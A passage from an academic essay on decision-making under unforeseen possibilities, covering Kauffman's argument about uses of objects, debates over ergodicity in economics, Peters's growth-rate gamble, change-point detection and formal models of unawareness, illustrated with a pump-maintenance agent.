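3. So nobody can give the invention of the wheel a probability before it happens.

The argument depends on the second premise, which is plausible for the wheel because inventing it consists mostly of having the idea. The premise is false for the aeroplane, one of Dequech's own examples. George Cayley sketched a craft with fixed wings and separate propulsion in 1799 and published his work on flight a decade later, so people could have bet on powered flight for most of the century before the Wright brothers achieved it. The wheel argument applies only until someone has the idea, and building the device may take another hundred years. The argument still limits anyone who plans far ahead, because many later devices will depend on ideas nobody has had when the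 plan begins.

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman extends the claim to the uses of ordinary objects. *Emergence of Organisms* argues that the uses of a screwdriver are indefinite and that nobody can state in advance which new ones will appear. *The World Is Not a Theorem* explains the reasoning using an engine block as an example.

1. Any object has many causal features, and each of them might serve some use. An engine block can be a tractor's chassis or a paperweight. Its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and one of its corners can crack a coconut.
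2. These uses have no natural order, so no use comes next after another in the way that 8 comes after 7.
3. Nobody can deduce a new use from the known ones. The fact that an engine block holds down paper does not imply that it will open a coconut.
4. So nobody can list all the uses in advance.

Kauffman's main interest is evolution. A protein may both catalyse a reaction and bear a load inside the cell, and natural selection might make use of either feature or a different one. *Emergence of Organisms* concludes that there can be no deductive theory of how the living world evolves.

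The fourth step doesn't follow from the others, because a procedure can list things that have no natural order by listing their descriptions. A computer could in principle print every string of up to 50 characters made from 26 letters and a space, including "crack a coconut on the corner of an engine block", without anyone deducing that use from an earlier one. But the printout would contain about 4 × 10⁷¹ strings and wouldn't show which uses work. Kauffman's argument is much stronger as a claim that nobody can identify in advance the few uses that will matter.

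Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) apply the argument to artificial agents in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They argue that algorithms can't deal with an object's uses because nobody can list those uses in advance. They conclude that, because today's AI agents run on algorithms, only organisms can find and exploit new uses, and AI in its current form can't achieve true general intelligence.

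The lack of a complete list of an object's uses doesn't imply that no algorithm can find new ones. Chess programs find good moves in positions that no programmer ever listed, and a language model can suggest opening a coconut with an engine block without anyone having stored that use. People don't carry a complete list of uses either, so the lack of one can't explain why organisms would succeed where machines fail. Roli and colleagues must also assume that organisms recognise useful possibilities in a way no algorithm can reproduce. They appeal to the agency of living things, which is a separate and more disputed claim. A narrower conclusion does hold for some machines. If a robot's planner chooses only among fixed types of object and action, it can't plan a use that those types don't express.

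### Ways to complete the list

A Bayesian can include a future invention in a list of possible states without knowing what it will be, by describing it coarsely. For example, a city deciding whether to build a tram line can include the state "someone invents a new transport device" and give it a probability. Suppose the line costs 100 and will be worth 130 if no such device appears, and the city puts the probability of a new device at 0.3. The device might leave the trams empty, making the line worth 0, or it might bring passengers to the stops, making the line worth 200. The expected net gain from building is then somewhere between −9 and 51, so the city still doesn't know whether to build, even though its list of states is complete and its probability for the device is precise.

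The city could pick an average value for the line in that state, though it has little evidence for any particular figure. Bradley and Drechsler describe a similar exchange for a catch-all state, which stands for every contingency the agent hasn't listed. This state completes the list, but its consequence is unknown and the agent can't assign it a probability. They think even this exchange fails, at least at first sight, if the agent might also have overlooked some consequences. The city knows that the new device would affect passenger numbers, but it can't set a range for a kind of harm or benefit it has never considered.

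A coarse description sometimes leaves out almost nothing that matters to the decision. If an investor has only to decide whether to buy a machine that may become obsolete, and its scrap price is the same whatever replaces it, good records of how long similar machines have lasted may supply the one probability the investor needs. Uncertainty about an invention that nobody can describe then becomes mild uncertainty about how long the machine will last. This is a counterexample to Bradley and Drechsler's thesis if they mean that every exchange makes the uncertainty more severe. However, they say that uncertainty is conserved only "in a very rough sense", and they give no common scale for comparing the severity of different kinds. Their thesis is most convincing when the decision depends on details that the coarse description leaves out, as it does for the tram line.

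A more ambitious approach is to list everything the agent could observe. An artificial agent's sensors supply a finite amount of data. If they send n bits at each reading, there are 2ⁿᵀ possible records after T readings. A pump alarm that reports on or off once a minute, for example, can produce 2⁶⁰ different records in an hour, or about 10¹⁸. These records are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, as Savage requires. The agent can write down a rule that generates all of them before it starts work, and the list will include its record of anything invented later.

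But the agent's owner cares about more than the records. If stopping the pump floods a basement that has no sensor, the record may be the same as for a harmless stop. An agent that assigns utilities only to records will then treat the two outcomes as equally good. Adding a sensor would help, but it would also change the list. The agent also needs a probability for each of the 10¹⁸ records, and if they include the effects of things that nobody has conceived, past data may be of little help in estimating those probabilities. The agent has replaced uncertainty about what belongs on the list with severe uncertainty about which records to expect and how much to value them.

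Others doubt that the difference between an unconceived possibility and an uncreated one matters to the agent. Dow reports that Feduzi and Runde question whether "unknowable unknowns" make sense within a Bayesian framework, because that framework requires a known state space. On their view, the idea makes sense only for events that someone could have imagined but didn't. The investor in 1937 would have had the same table, probabilities and calculations whether the missing machine was already in a workshop or nobody would think of it for another thirteen years. A single theory of unawareness could therefore cover both cases, and an agent could use it without first deciding whether the future is open.

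Treating epistemic and ontological uncertainty alike would throw away useful information, because an agent that can't name a missing possibility may still know whether it already exists or has yet to be created. A biologist has good reason to think that undiscovered beetles exist, so setting more traps makes sense. An investor could search every laboratory and still not find an invention that nobody has thought of. Suppose a search costs 10 and has a 0.4 chance of revealing an existing hazard in time to prevent a loss of 50. Its expected benefit is 20, so the agent should pay for it. If the hazard depends on something that hasn't been created yet, the same search can't find it and wastes the 10. The agent would do better to keep its options open, which Dequech gives as a lasting reason for holding money rather than assets that are hard to sell.

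## Non-ergodicity and changing probability distributions

Paul Davidson, an American follower of Keynes, also thought that people hold money because they can't foresee the future. He argued that they have reason to do so over the long run only if the economy is non-ergodic, and that in a non-ergodic economy past data give no reliable probabilities for the future. If he is right, a Bayesian agent in such an economy would learn little of use by updating on past data. But economists have used "ergodic" in more than one sense, and Davidson's conclusion depends on which he means.

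### Ergodicity and stationarity

If a thousand people each toss a coin once a day for many years, the time average is the share of heads that one person gets over those years. The ensemble average is the probability-weighted average over all possible histories. The share of heads among the thousand people on a single day approximates it. A process is ergodic if the time average along almost every history approaches the ensemble average as the history gets longer. It is stationary if its probabilities don't depend on the date, so that any run of days has the same joint distribution as any other run of the same length.

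A process can be stationary without being ergodic. Suppose everyone draws a coin from a bag at the start, keeps it, and flips it once a day. Half the coins land heads 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. Before anyone draws, the chance that a given person gets heads is 0.5 on every day, and the process is stationary. But each person's time average will approach 0.3 or 0.7, depending on their coin, rather than 0.5.

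| Process | Stationary? | Time average equals ensemble average? |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses of a fair coin | Yes | Yes |
| Tosses of a coin kept from the mixed bag | Yes | No |
| Errors of a scale that average zero but are larger on Mondays | No | Yes |
| Running total of heads minus tails | No | No |

*Reconsidering ergodicity and fundamental uncertainty* (Rosser, 2015) argues that a non-stationary series may be ergodic, and the scale illustrates this. Mathematicians often define ergodicity only for stationary processes, and Davidson follows them in treating stationarity as a necessary condition. Under that definition, the scale would not count as ergodic.

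### Davidson's argument

Davidson (2012), in *What Makes Economists So Sure of Themselves, Anyway?*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows.

1. To estimate the probabilities of future events reliably, a forecaster would need a sample of data from the future, which nobody can have.
2. Past data can stand in for that sample only if the process that generates them is ergodic.
3. The economy is not ergodic, because the actions of people and governments can permanently change how it works.
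4. So past data give no reliable basis for the probabilities of future economic outcomes.

For the third step, Davidson cites Robert Solow, who said that much of what economists observe can't be treated as a stationary process "without straining credulity", and Keynes, who objected to the work of the early econometrician Jan Tinbergen on the grounds that the economic environment changes over time. Davidson's main target was the theory of rational expectations, in which people's subjective probabilities match the objective probabilities that govern events. *Is Probability Theory Relevant for Uncertainty?* (Davidson, 1991) separates routine decisions, where the economy may behave ergodically, from crucial ones, where it probably doesn't.

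*A Response to John Kay's Essay on the State of Economics*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, compares the economy with the solar system. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to within seconds, and nothing Congress does will change its date. The essay concludes that in an ergodic world the future is predetermined. That is a much stronger claim than the one about averages. Tosses of a fair coin are ergodic, but ergodicity does not determine how tomorrow's toss will land.

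### Could anyone tell?

The economist Rod O'Donnell criticized Davidson on several grounds, including his use of two definitions. In *A critique of the ergodic/nonergodic approach to uncertainty*, O'Donnell (2014) argues that Davidson's approach is untenable because it leaves people unable to know which kind of world they live in. The averages have to agree only in the limit of an infinite history, which nobody ever observes. O'Donnell would instead base Keynes's uncertainty on the limits of human knowledge.

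Davidson replied that the same argument would prevent astronomers from knowing whether the solar system is ergodic, even though they predict eclipses to the minute. Olesen (2016) reviews the exchange in *Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?* (ENE stands for ergodic/nonergodic). Olesen grants Davidson less on this point than on most others, because O'Donnell (2016), in *Second contribution to the ENE critique*, limits the objection to economics. The eclipse example shows that finite evidence can support a theory about an unlimited future, but astronomers rely on knowing how planets move and never had to compare a time average with an ensemble average. Davidson would need comparable evidence that the workings of the economy change, and some exists. For example, when a government floats a currency it has fixed to the dollar for twenty years, a finite record is enough to show that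 the exchange rate starts to behave differently.

For the mixed bag of coins, O'Donnell's objection is even stronger than he made it. Someone who tosses one coin forever and gets 70% heads still can't tell from that record whether the bag held any other kind of coin. Economists have only one history of the world economy, so even an infinite series might not reveal this kind of non-ergodicity. The non-ergodicity would also make no difference to forecasting, because the person will never toss a different coin.

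Davidson also objected that O'Donnell's scepticism helps opponents of government intervention, because if nobody can know how the economy works, there is little reason to expect policy to improve it. That is a reason to dislike O'Donnell's view, but it does not affect whether anyone can verify that an economy is non-ergodic.

Carrión Álvarez and Ehnts (2016), in *Samuelson and Davidson on ergodicity*, use chaos theory to argue that an ergodic system can still be unpredictable. Repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) gives a deterministic system. It is also ergodic, with a long-run average of 1/2 from almost every starting point. But a small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one millionth covers the whole range after about 20 steps and makes the forecast worthless.

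This refutes the view that ergodicity is the same as a knowable future. It is a weaker objection to Davidson's statistical claim, because the chaotic system still has reliable probabilities. In the long run x is below 1/2 half the time, and an insurer could price a policy on that basis. Carrión Álvarez and Ehnts prefer to distinguish stochastic randomness, which has stable probabilities, from nonstochastic randomness, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov described and which lacks them. They also say that only mathematical systems can be ergodic or non-ergodic, and that the economy is not a mathematical system. But the solar system isn't one either, and a model of it can still have properties that matter for prediction.

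Rosser adds that a changing series may become stationary after a simple transformation. In repeated coin tosses, the range of likely values for the running total of heads minus tails widens without limit, but each change in the total is a single toss with known odds. A continuing rise in wages or prices therefore does not prove that their future is incalculable. Rosser thinks Keynes's uncertainty came both from the world and from the limits of what people know about it.

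Davidson (2016), in *Rejoinder to Rosser, O'Donnell, and Carrión Álvarez and Ehnts on their criticisms*, returned to Keynes's statements about applying probability to historical data. This defends a reading of Keynes but does not advance the second step of the argument. Olesen suggests that the dispute might never have begun if Davidson had written about whether the economy is repetitive and avoided the word "ergodic".

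### The Pólya urn

A process studied by the mathematician George Pólya is a good test of that second step. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. After n draws, of which r were red, the urn holds n + 2 balls and r + 1 of them are red. The probability that the next ball is red is therefore

(r + 1) / (n + 2).

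As more balls are drawn, the share of red balls settles to a different value in each history, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The ensemble average is 1/2. The urn is therefore non-ergodic, and early chance draws have permanent effects. A first red ball raises the chance of a second from 1/2 to 2/3, much as a new technology may attract users because it already has some. Davies (2002) claims in *Two Cheers for This Year's Nobel Prize* that most processes with positive feedback are non-ergodic and that most interesting economic processes have such feedback.

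Now suppose a Bayesian sees only the colours and knows nothing about the added balls. She thinks she is watching tosses of a coin with an unknown bias p, and her prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After r reds in n draws, her probability for red on the next draw is the average of p under her updated beliefs:

∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ dp / ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ dp = (r + 1) / (n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is the urn's own formula. After eight reds in ten draws, both give 9/12, or 0.75. She is wrong about how the colours come about, and every probability she states is correct.

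She succeeds because the order of the colours doesn't affect a sequence's probability. Red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and black, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. De Finetti proved that any infinite sequence with this property has the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias was chosen at random beforehand. More generally, every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones. A Bayesian facing a stationary but non-ergodic process can therefore treat the problem as ordinary ignorance about which ergodic process she is in, and she learns more about that as her history gets longer.

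So Davidson's second step is false. Past data can be an excellent guide to a non-ergodic process, provided they come from the same history the forecaster is in. A forecaster who sees eight reds in ten draws and still forecasts 1/2 goes wrong by using the average over many urns. Davidson could fairly answer that the urn is too simple an example, since its rule never changes and it never produces a green ball. But his argument would then rest on changes of rule and possibilities that nobody has listed, rather than on non-ergodicity.

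### Peters's gamble

The physicist Ole Peters also appeals to ergodicity, but his objection is different. Davidson denies that we know the probabilities of distant events, whereas Peters takes the probabilities as given and objects to how economists average over them. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he argues that attention to ergodicity would solve many puzzles in economic theory.

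His standard example is a fair coin toss that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The expected factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But over many rounds a player gets about as many heads as tails, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, a loss of about 5%. Someone who starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds has an expected wealth of about $13,150, because a few players who win enormous sums raise the average. The median player finishes with 52 cents, and only about 14% of players finish ahead.

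Peters recommends maximising the rate at which wealth grows over time. Here that means working with the logarithm of wealth, which rises by 0.405 on heads and falls by 0.511 on tails. These changes have the same distribution in every round, so their time average equals their ensemble average, which is −0.053. The player should decline to stake everything. (Staking a quarter of one's wealth each round would be worthwhile, with typical growth of about 0.6%.)

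An economist can reach the same conclusion without mentioning ergodicity. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the utility of money is proportional to its logarithm. A person with that utility function computes the same −0.053 and turns the gamble down. *Foundations of Statistics* never required anyone to maximise expected money. The forum discussion in *Meetup Notes* raises the suspicion that Peters's argument yields logarithmic utility only because he assumes that growth is the goal.

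The theories do disagree about other gambles. If the factors are 1.6 and 0.65, wealth typically grows by about 2% a round, so Peters would recommend playing. A more cautious person, whose utility is −1/wealth, would decline. That choice is rational under expected utility theory but contradicts Peters's rule.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) make this objection in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. They say that expected utility is a theory of single choices and does not assume ergodicity, and that Peters underrates differences in what people want. They also consider a choice between a large certain loss and a gamble that almost certainly brings a gain but has a minute chance of a still larger loss. If the larger loss would take everything the person owns, it would end all growth, so maximising the growth rate means choosing the certain loss even when the chance of ruin is one in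 a billion. Logarithmic utility has the same defect, but an expected-utility maximiser can use a different function.

John Kay rejects the claim that people should have a probability for everything, but he sided with expected utility here. He and Matthew Ford argued in 2023 that growth-rate maximisation avoids the problem of choice under uncertainty, because the growth rate is practically certain over an infinite time. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, call this a misunderstanding and say that their theory involves uncertainty. Ford and Kay (2024), in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, maintain that nobody has answered their argument. The 100-round game supports Ford and Kay to some extent. A player still has a 14% chance of finishing ahead, sometimes by a large amount, and deciding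 whether that chance is worth the likely loss requires a preference about risk as well as a growth rate.

### The Copenhagen experiment

Peters's theory, unlike a fixed utility function, predicts that a person's attitude to risk will depend on whether gambles add to wealth or multiply it. Someone maximising growth should care only about expected money when gambles add or subtract fixed sums, but should act as though utility were logarithmic when gambles multiply wealth. David Meder and colleagues tested this prediction with about twenty people in Copenhagen in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021).

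Each participant took part on two days and began each day with 1,000 Danish kroner. They first learned the effect of each abstract image by watching it change their wealth. On the additive day, each image added or removed a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the multiplicative day, each image multiplied wealth by a factor between about 0.45 and 2.24. Participants then chose repeatedly between two gambles, each offering two images at even odds, and the experimenters applied some of the chosen gambles to their money.

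Meder and colleagues fitted a utility function with one parameter for risk aversion. A value of 0 means caring only about expected money, and 1 means logarithmic utility. Peters's theory predicts 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The estimates were close to these values, and risk aversion was higher when the gambles were multiplicative.

The Copenhagen result is striking for so small a sample, but it doesn't show that people maximise growth. Doctor and colleagues object that people may have become cautious because multiplicative gambles are harder to calculate and their odds may seem less clear. They also criticise the analysis for judging each choice by itself when several gambles combined to determine the final payment. Arne Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2022) later ran a related test with stated choices and put some participants under time pressure. The pressure made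 people more likely to choose the option with the higher growth rate in multiplicative gambles, but made no difference in additive ones. This fits Peters's theory, though the test used a different design and can't confirm the Copenhagen numbers.

### Non-ergodic rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error, usually to maximise its expected total reward. An agent trained this way on Peters's gamble would learn to stake everything in every round. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) argues that policies chosen to maximise expected return are not robust when rewards are non-ergodic, as they are in this gamble, and proposes learning a transformation of the rewards from data.

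The method estimates how the size of changes in the agent's accumulated reward depends on how much it has accumulated so far. It then rescales the reward so that changes have about the same spread at every level. In Peters's gamble, wins and losses are proportional to wealth, so the right rescaling is the logarithm. The agent then trains on changes in the rescaled reward. The paper reports that this worked on standard benchmark tasks. According to *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), the method's main limitation is that the agent needs a whole trajectory of returns before it can learn the rescaling. *Beyond expected value* (2025) avoids learning one. It estimates the growth rate directly from the observed rewards and adds it to the usual objective with a weight between 0 and 1.

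In Bayesian terms, these methods change the agent's utility function, not its beliefs. They are useful because an agent that conditions correctly on the evidence can still ruin itself by maximising the wrong average. But the estimates come from past rewards, so an agent that has learned to expect multiplicative gains has no protection if the environment changes and gains stop being multiplicative.

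### When the distribution shifts

The econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon (2014), in *Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting*, put the problem of change more exactly than Davidson did. Suppose a shop's monthly sales vary randomly around a mean of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. The best forecast for next month, given everything the owner knows, is 100. A competitor then opens without warning and the mean drops to 80. The expected forecast error is

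E_new[sales − forecast] = 80 − 100 = −20.

The owner calculated the conditional expectation correctly, but from a distribution that no longer applies. Economic models often assume that people's forecasts are right on average, and rely on the law of iterated expectations, by which today's expectation of tomorrow's forecast equals today's forecast. The law is a theorem about a single probability distribution, and Hendry and Mizon point out that it doesn't hold between the old distribution and the new one.

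The bias can last a long time if the owner forecasts with the average of all past sales. With 100 months of data from before the competitor opened, ten months of sales at about 80 lower the forecast only to 98.2. Using last month's sales as the forecast would remove the bias after one month, but the random errors would be larger, typically about 7, compared with 5 for a forecaster who knew the new mean. Hendry has long recommended forecasts that adapt quickly, to keep this kind of bias from lasting.

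None of this requires a non-ergodic economy. If competitors opened and closed with fixed probabilities, the whole process could be stationary and ergodic, and an owner who ignored them would still make the same mistake.

### Priors over change points

A Bayesian can reply that the owner should have allowed for a shift. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes an algorithm that keeps a probability for each possible date of the latest change and updates these probabilities with every observation.

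Suppose the owner thinks there is a 1% chance each month that mean sales jump to a new level, and that the new level would have a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 30. The forecast for next month is still 100, so the first month after the competitor opens is still a surprise. But the owner now gives sales of 80 or less a probability of about 0.0026, some 80 times what it would be with no allowance for shifts. When sales of 80 arrive, Bayes' rule compares two explanations:

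| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of 80 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean still 100 | 0.99 | 0.000027 | 0.000026 |
| Mean has shifted | 0.01 | 0.0106 | 0.000106 |

The probability of a shift rises to 0.80 after one month, and the next forecast drops to about 85. A second month at 80 makes it almost certain that the mean has shifted. The law of iterated expectations also holds again, because the owner has one distribution over the whole sequence, including shifts. The forecast is biased relative to the new mean for the first month, but the owner had considered a rise as likely as a fall.

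This is a strong reply to Hendry and Mizon wherever the agent knows what kind of shift to expect. The prior above covers jumps in the mean, but suppose the competitor instead starts holding a sale every other month, so that the shop's sales alternate between 60 and 140. After each month the agent infers that the mean has jumped and forecasts roughly the same sales again, so it is wrong by nearly 80. The old forecast of 100 would have been wrong by only 40. If the agent could also revise the 1%, it would come to expect a jump every month and return to forecasting about 100, but it still wouldn't predict the alternation.

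The owner can add alternating sales to the list of possible changes, along with gradual trends and changes in the spread, and give each a prior. Updating will then detect any that occur, if the data are clear enough. But someone has to think of each form beforehand. Suppose customers stop buying the shop's goods and begin renting them, under a kind of contract that didn't exist when the owner wrote the model. Sales fall to almost nothing while the business prospers, and the change-point model shows a sudden drop in mean sales to near zero.

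## Why Bayesian updating cannot reach an unforeseen state

The shop owner whose customers start renting under a new kind of contract can condition correctly on every month's sales and still never learn what has happened. The general argument behind this example is the main objection to Bayesian updating as a complete account of learning:

1. Conditioning only redistributes probability among events in the prior's state space.
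2. An event that the agent did not foresee is not in that space.
3. So conditioning never gives such an event a probability, whatever evidence arrives.
4. Real agents meet events that they did not foresee.
5. So real agents need some way of changing their beliefs besides conditioning.

The first premise follows from the definition of conditioning, which uses only the agent's old probabilities. The fourth is hard to deny. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) borrows an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations would rule out the driveway he wanted. A Bayesian who rejects the conclusion usually has to dispute the second premise by finding a description broad enough to include the unforeseen event.

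### A cracked casing

Suppose the pump's valve is sound but its casing has cracked, and the leak sets off the alarm at every reading. The maintenance agent's model has only one variable, whether the valve is worn or sound. After four alarms, the agent assigns a probability of 0.999 to wear. A mechanic fits a new valve and the agent lowers its prior for wear to 0.01, but four more alarms raise the probability to 0.985. The agent could keep ordering valves indefinitely. Its probabilities for a worn valve and a sound one always add up to 1, so no run of alarms can lower both.

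The agent's list of states is complete in one sense, since the valve must be either worn or sound, and "valve sound" covers pumps with cracked casings as well as intact ones. But the agent's likelihood is wrong, because it assumes that a pump with a sound valve sets off the alarm 10% of the time, while this pump, with its cracked casing, does so every time. Savage's method of splitting states would solve the problem, but the agent can't apply it here because it has no concept of a casing. The second premise is therefore true in a limited sense. The actual situation may fall within a listed state, but the agent has no event that picks out the crack, so it can't give the crack a probability or condition on it.

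### Zero probability and no probability

An agent might instead list the crack but give it a probability of zero, which no number of alarms can raise. A small positive prior avoids this problem. If the agent gives a cracked casing with a sound valve a prior of 0.001, and knows that such a crack always sets off the alarm, the crack becomes a more probable explanation than wear after 51 alarms in a row. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended giving probabilities of zero and one only to logical falsehoods and logical truths, and called this Cromwell's rule.

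The original pump agent already follows Cromwell's rule for everything on its list, because its priors are 0.2 and 0.8. The rule can't help with the crack, which isn't on the list and so has no prior to raise. A prior that gives some weight to every hypothesis a computer could express extends the rule to many more hypotheses, but still only to those the agent's language can describe.

Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, gives an example in which the evidence has no prior probability. A patient may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor calls to say that C has two variants and that his tests rule out the second. The patient has learned that he has A, B or the first variant of C, but he can't condition on this because he had never considered it. His old probabilities still limit how likely the evidence can be. The second variant can have at most the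 1/4 he gave to C, so the probability of the evidence must be between 3/4 and 1. Piermont counts an event as impossible for the patient only if no extension of his old probabilities could give it a positive probability.

For the cracked casing, the old probabilities impose no such limit. The casing can crack whether the valve is worn or sound, so the agent could give the crack any probability from 0 to 1 without changing its probabilities for the valve. Learning that the casing is cracked could then change the probability of wear to almost any value. Piermont regards this as appropriate, because evidence unrelated to anything the agent had considered can change how it sees everything.

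In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) represent a standard Bayesian as giving zero probability to every hypothesis left off the list, since the probabilities of those on it already add up to one. But someone who has never considered a hypothesis may choose differently from someone who gives it zero probability. Suppose one version of a contract for a pump pays the buyer $50 if the casing is cracked, and another pays $50 if it is intact. A buyer who is certain that the casing is intact ignores the first clause but would pay up to $50 for the second. A buyer who has never thought about casings, and skims the small print, pays nothing extra for either. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, uses this pattern to define unawareness. A person is unaware of an event if their choices don't depend on what an act yields when the event happens or on what it yields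 when the event doesn't happen. The test is hard to carry out, because asking the second buyer to compare the two clauses would draw attention to the casing.

### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

Economists had hoped to describe unawareness within an ordinary state space by weakening what the agent knows about its own ignorance. Dekel and colleagues proved that this can't work if unawareness has three properties that seem essential to it. In their model, an event E is a set of states, K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E. The three conditions are:

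- **Plausibility.** An agent that is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E.
- **KU introspection.** An agent never knows that it is unaware of E in particular, though it may know that it is unaware of something.
- **AU introspection.** An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Standard models also assume necessitation, meaning that the agent always knows whatever is true in every state. Schipper (2014) gives a four-step proof in *Unawareness*. Let E be the event that the casing is cracked.

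1. Suppose the agent is unaware of the crack. By AU introspection, it is unaware of the event U(E).
2. By plausibility, applied this time to U(E), it doesn't know that it doesn't know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, the agent never knows U(E). So "the agent doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state.
4. There is therefore something true in every state that the agent doesn't know, which contradicts necessitation.

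Writing Ω for the set of all states and ¬ for "not", the whole proof is

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

so there is no state in which the agent is unaware of anything.

Dropping necessitation doesn't help much. Standard models also assume monotonicity: if E implies F, an agent that knows E also knows F. Every event implies Ω, so an agent that doesn't know Ω can't know anything. When Dekel and colleagues drop monotonicity as well, they find a small model that satisfies all three conditions and allows some unawareness. But in that model, the agent can be aware of a statement without knowing that the statement implies itself. If we require agents to know such trivial truths about anything they are aware of, an agent that is unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

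The theorem is about knowledge, but it applies to Bayesian agents too. Schipper points out in a survey that probabilistic beliefs satisfy necessitation, because the whole state space always has probability one. Ambiguous beliefs satisfy it too, so replacing the prior with a set of priors doesn't avoid the result.

An example from Dekel and colleagues shows where earlier models went wrong. A dog would bark at a human intruder, and a cat would howl if the intruder were a dog. Holmes hears neither sound and concludes that nobody came. Watson also hears neither but draws no conclusion, so he still thinks the intruder could have been a human or a dog, or that nobody came. He doesn't know that there was a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, which looks like unawareness. But when Dekel and colleagues worked out the rest of the model, they found that Watson is aware of being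 unaware of a human intruder, which makes no sense. He has the full list of possibilities but has reasoned badly about it.

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions. The first is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The second is that an agent that knows one statement also knows any other that is true in exactly the same states. They prefer to give up the first, because a standard model uses the same states for the analyst's account of the world and for the agent's. An analyst can say whether the casing is cracked in each state, but in the states the agent considers, the statement that it is cracked is neither true nor false.

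*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that Dekel and colleagues don't establish that the theorem rules out an ordinary state space, and that a single state space may well be adequate for two of three notions of awareness. The notion that matters for the central argument is failing to foresee something. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, a doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS because she hadn't foreseen such a disease, whereas a doctor who has heard the name but can't explain it knows there is something she doesn't know. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, rejects necessitation for agents that are unaware of something and proposes a revised version. If such a repair keeps a single state space and the three conditions, it must also deny that agents always know the trivial truths about what they are aware of. That seems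 a serious drawback when the agent could have a smaller state space than the analyst.

### State spaces of different richness

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replace the single state space with several, ordered by how much they can describe. For the pump there are four:

| What the space can describe | States |
|---|---|
| Valve and casing | worn and cracked; worn and intact; sound and cracked; sound and intact |
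| Valve only | worn; sound |
| Casing only | cracked; intact |
| Neither | one state with no description |

We map each state in a richer space to one state in each poorer space by deleting whatever the poorer space can't describe. "Sound and cracked" becomes "sound" in the valve-only space. The spaces, ordered by how much they can describe, form what mathematicians call a lattice.

The event that the casing is cracked contains the three states that describe it as cracked, and its negation contains the three that describe it as intact. The other three states do not describe the casing and belong to neither event. When the valve is sound and the casing is cracked, the maintenance agent considers only "worn" and "sound" from the valve-only space possible. Neither state is in the event or its negation, so the agent is unaware of the crack.

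The proof now fails at its third step. "The agent doesn't know that it is unaware of the crack" is true in every state that can describe a crack, but it has no truth value in the valve-only states. It is no longer true everywhere, so necessitation doesn't require the agent to know it. The agent still knows every tautology it can express, including that the valve is worn or not worn. Heifetz and colleagues show that their model satisfies all three conditions from the theorem, along with most of the usual properties of knowledge.

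The model also explains why rational people might trade purely on speculation. In Schipper's version of their main example, shares in a firm are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might take $20 off the price, but has never thought of an innovation that might add $20. A buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. The owner therefore thinks the shares are worth at most $100 and the buyer thinks they are worth at least $100, so both may be happy to trade at that price. Earlier theorems had ruled out such trade when the traders' rationality is common knowledge, but those theorems assumed that everyone had the same list of possibilities.

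Only someone who already knows about the casing can write down the richest of the four spaces. Engineers can therefore use this model to describe what the maintenance agent is missing, but the agent can't use it to discover the crack. The agent still conditions in the usual way within the valve-only space, and nothing in the alarm record moves it into a richer one. The model strengthens the central argument by making its second premise precise.

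### The catch-all hypothesis

A Bayesian can answer by adding the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed such a catch-all hypothesis in 1970 to keep an open mind, and suggested giving it no numerical prior. In 1992, John Earman described scientists as taking probability from the catch-all when they think of a new theory. He worried that this would use up its probability, leaving later theories with smaller and smaller priors.

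The catch-all weakens the second premise, because an unforeseen cause now falls under an item on the list. The catch-all can also have a prior. As Schipper points out in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2022), someone who has never conceived of a particular thing can still have a degree of belief that something new will turn up. An engineer who has found no explanation in the manual for one pump fault in twenty could reasonably give the catch-all a prior of 0.05.

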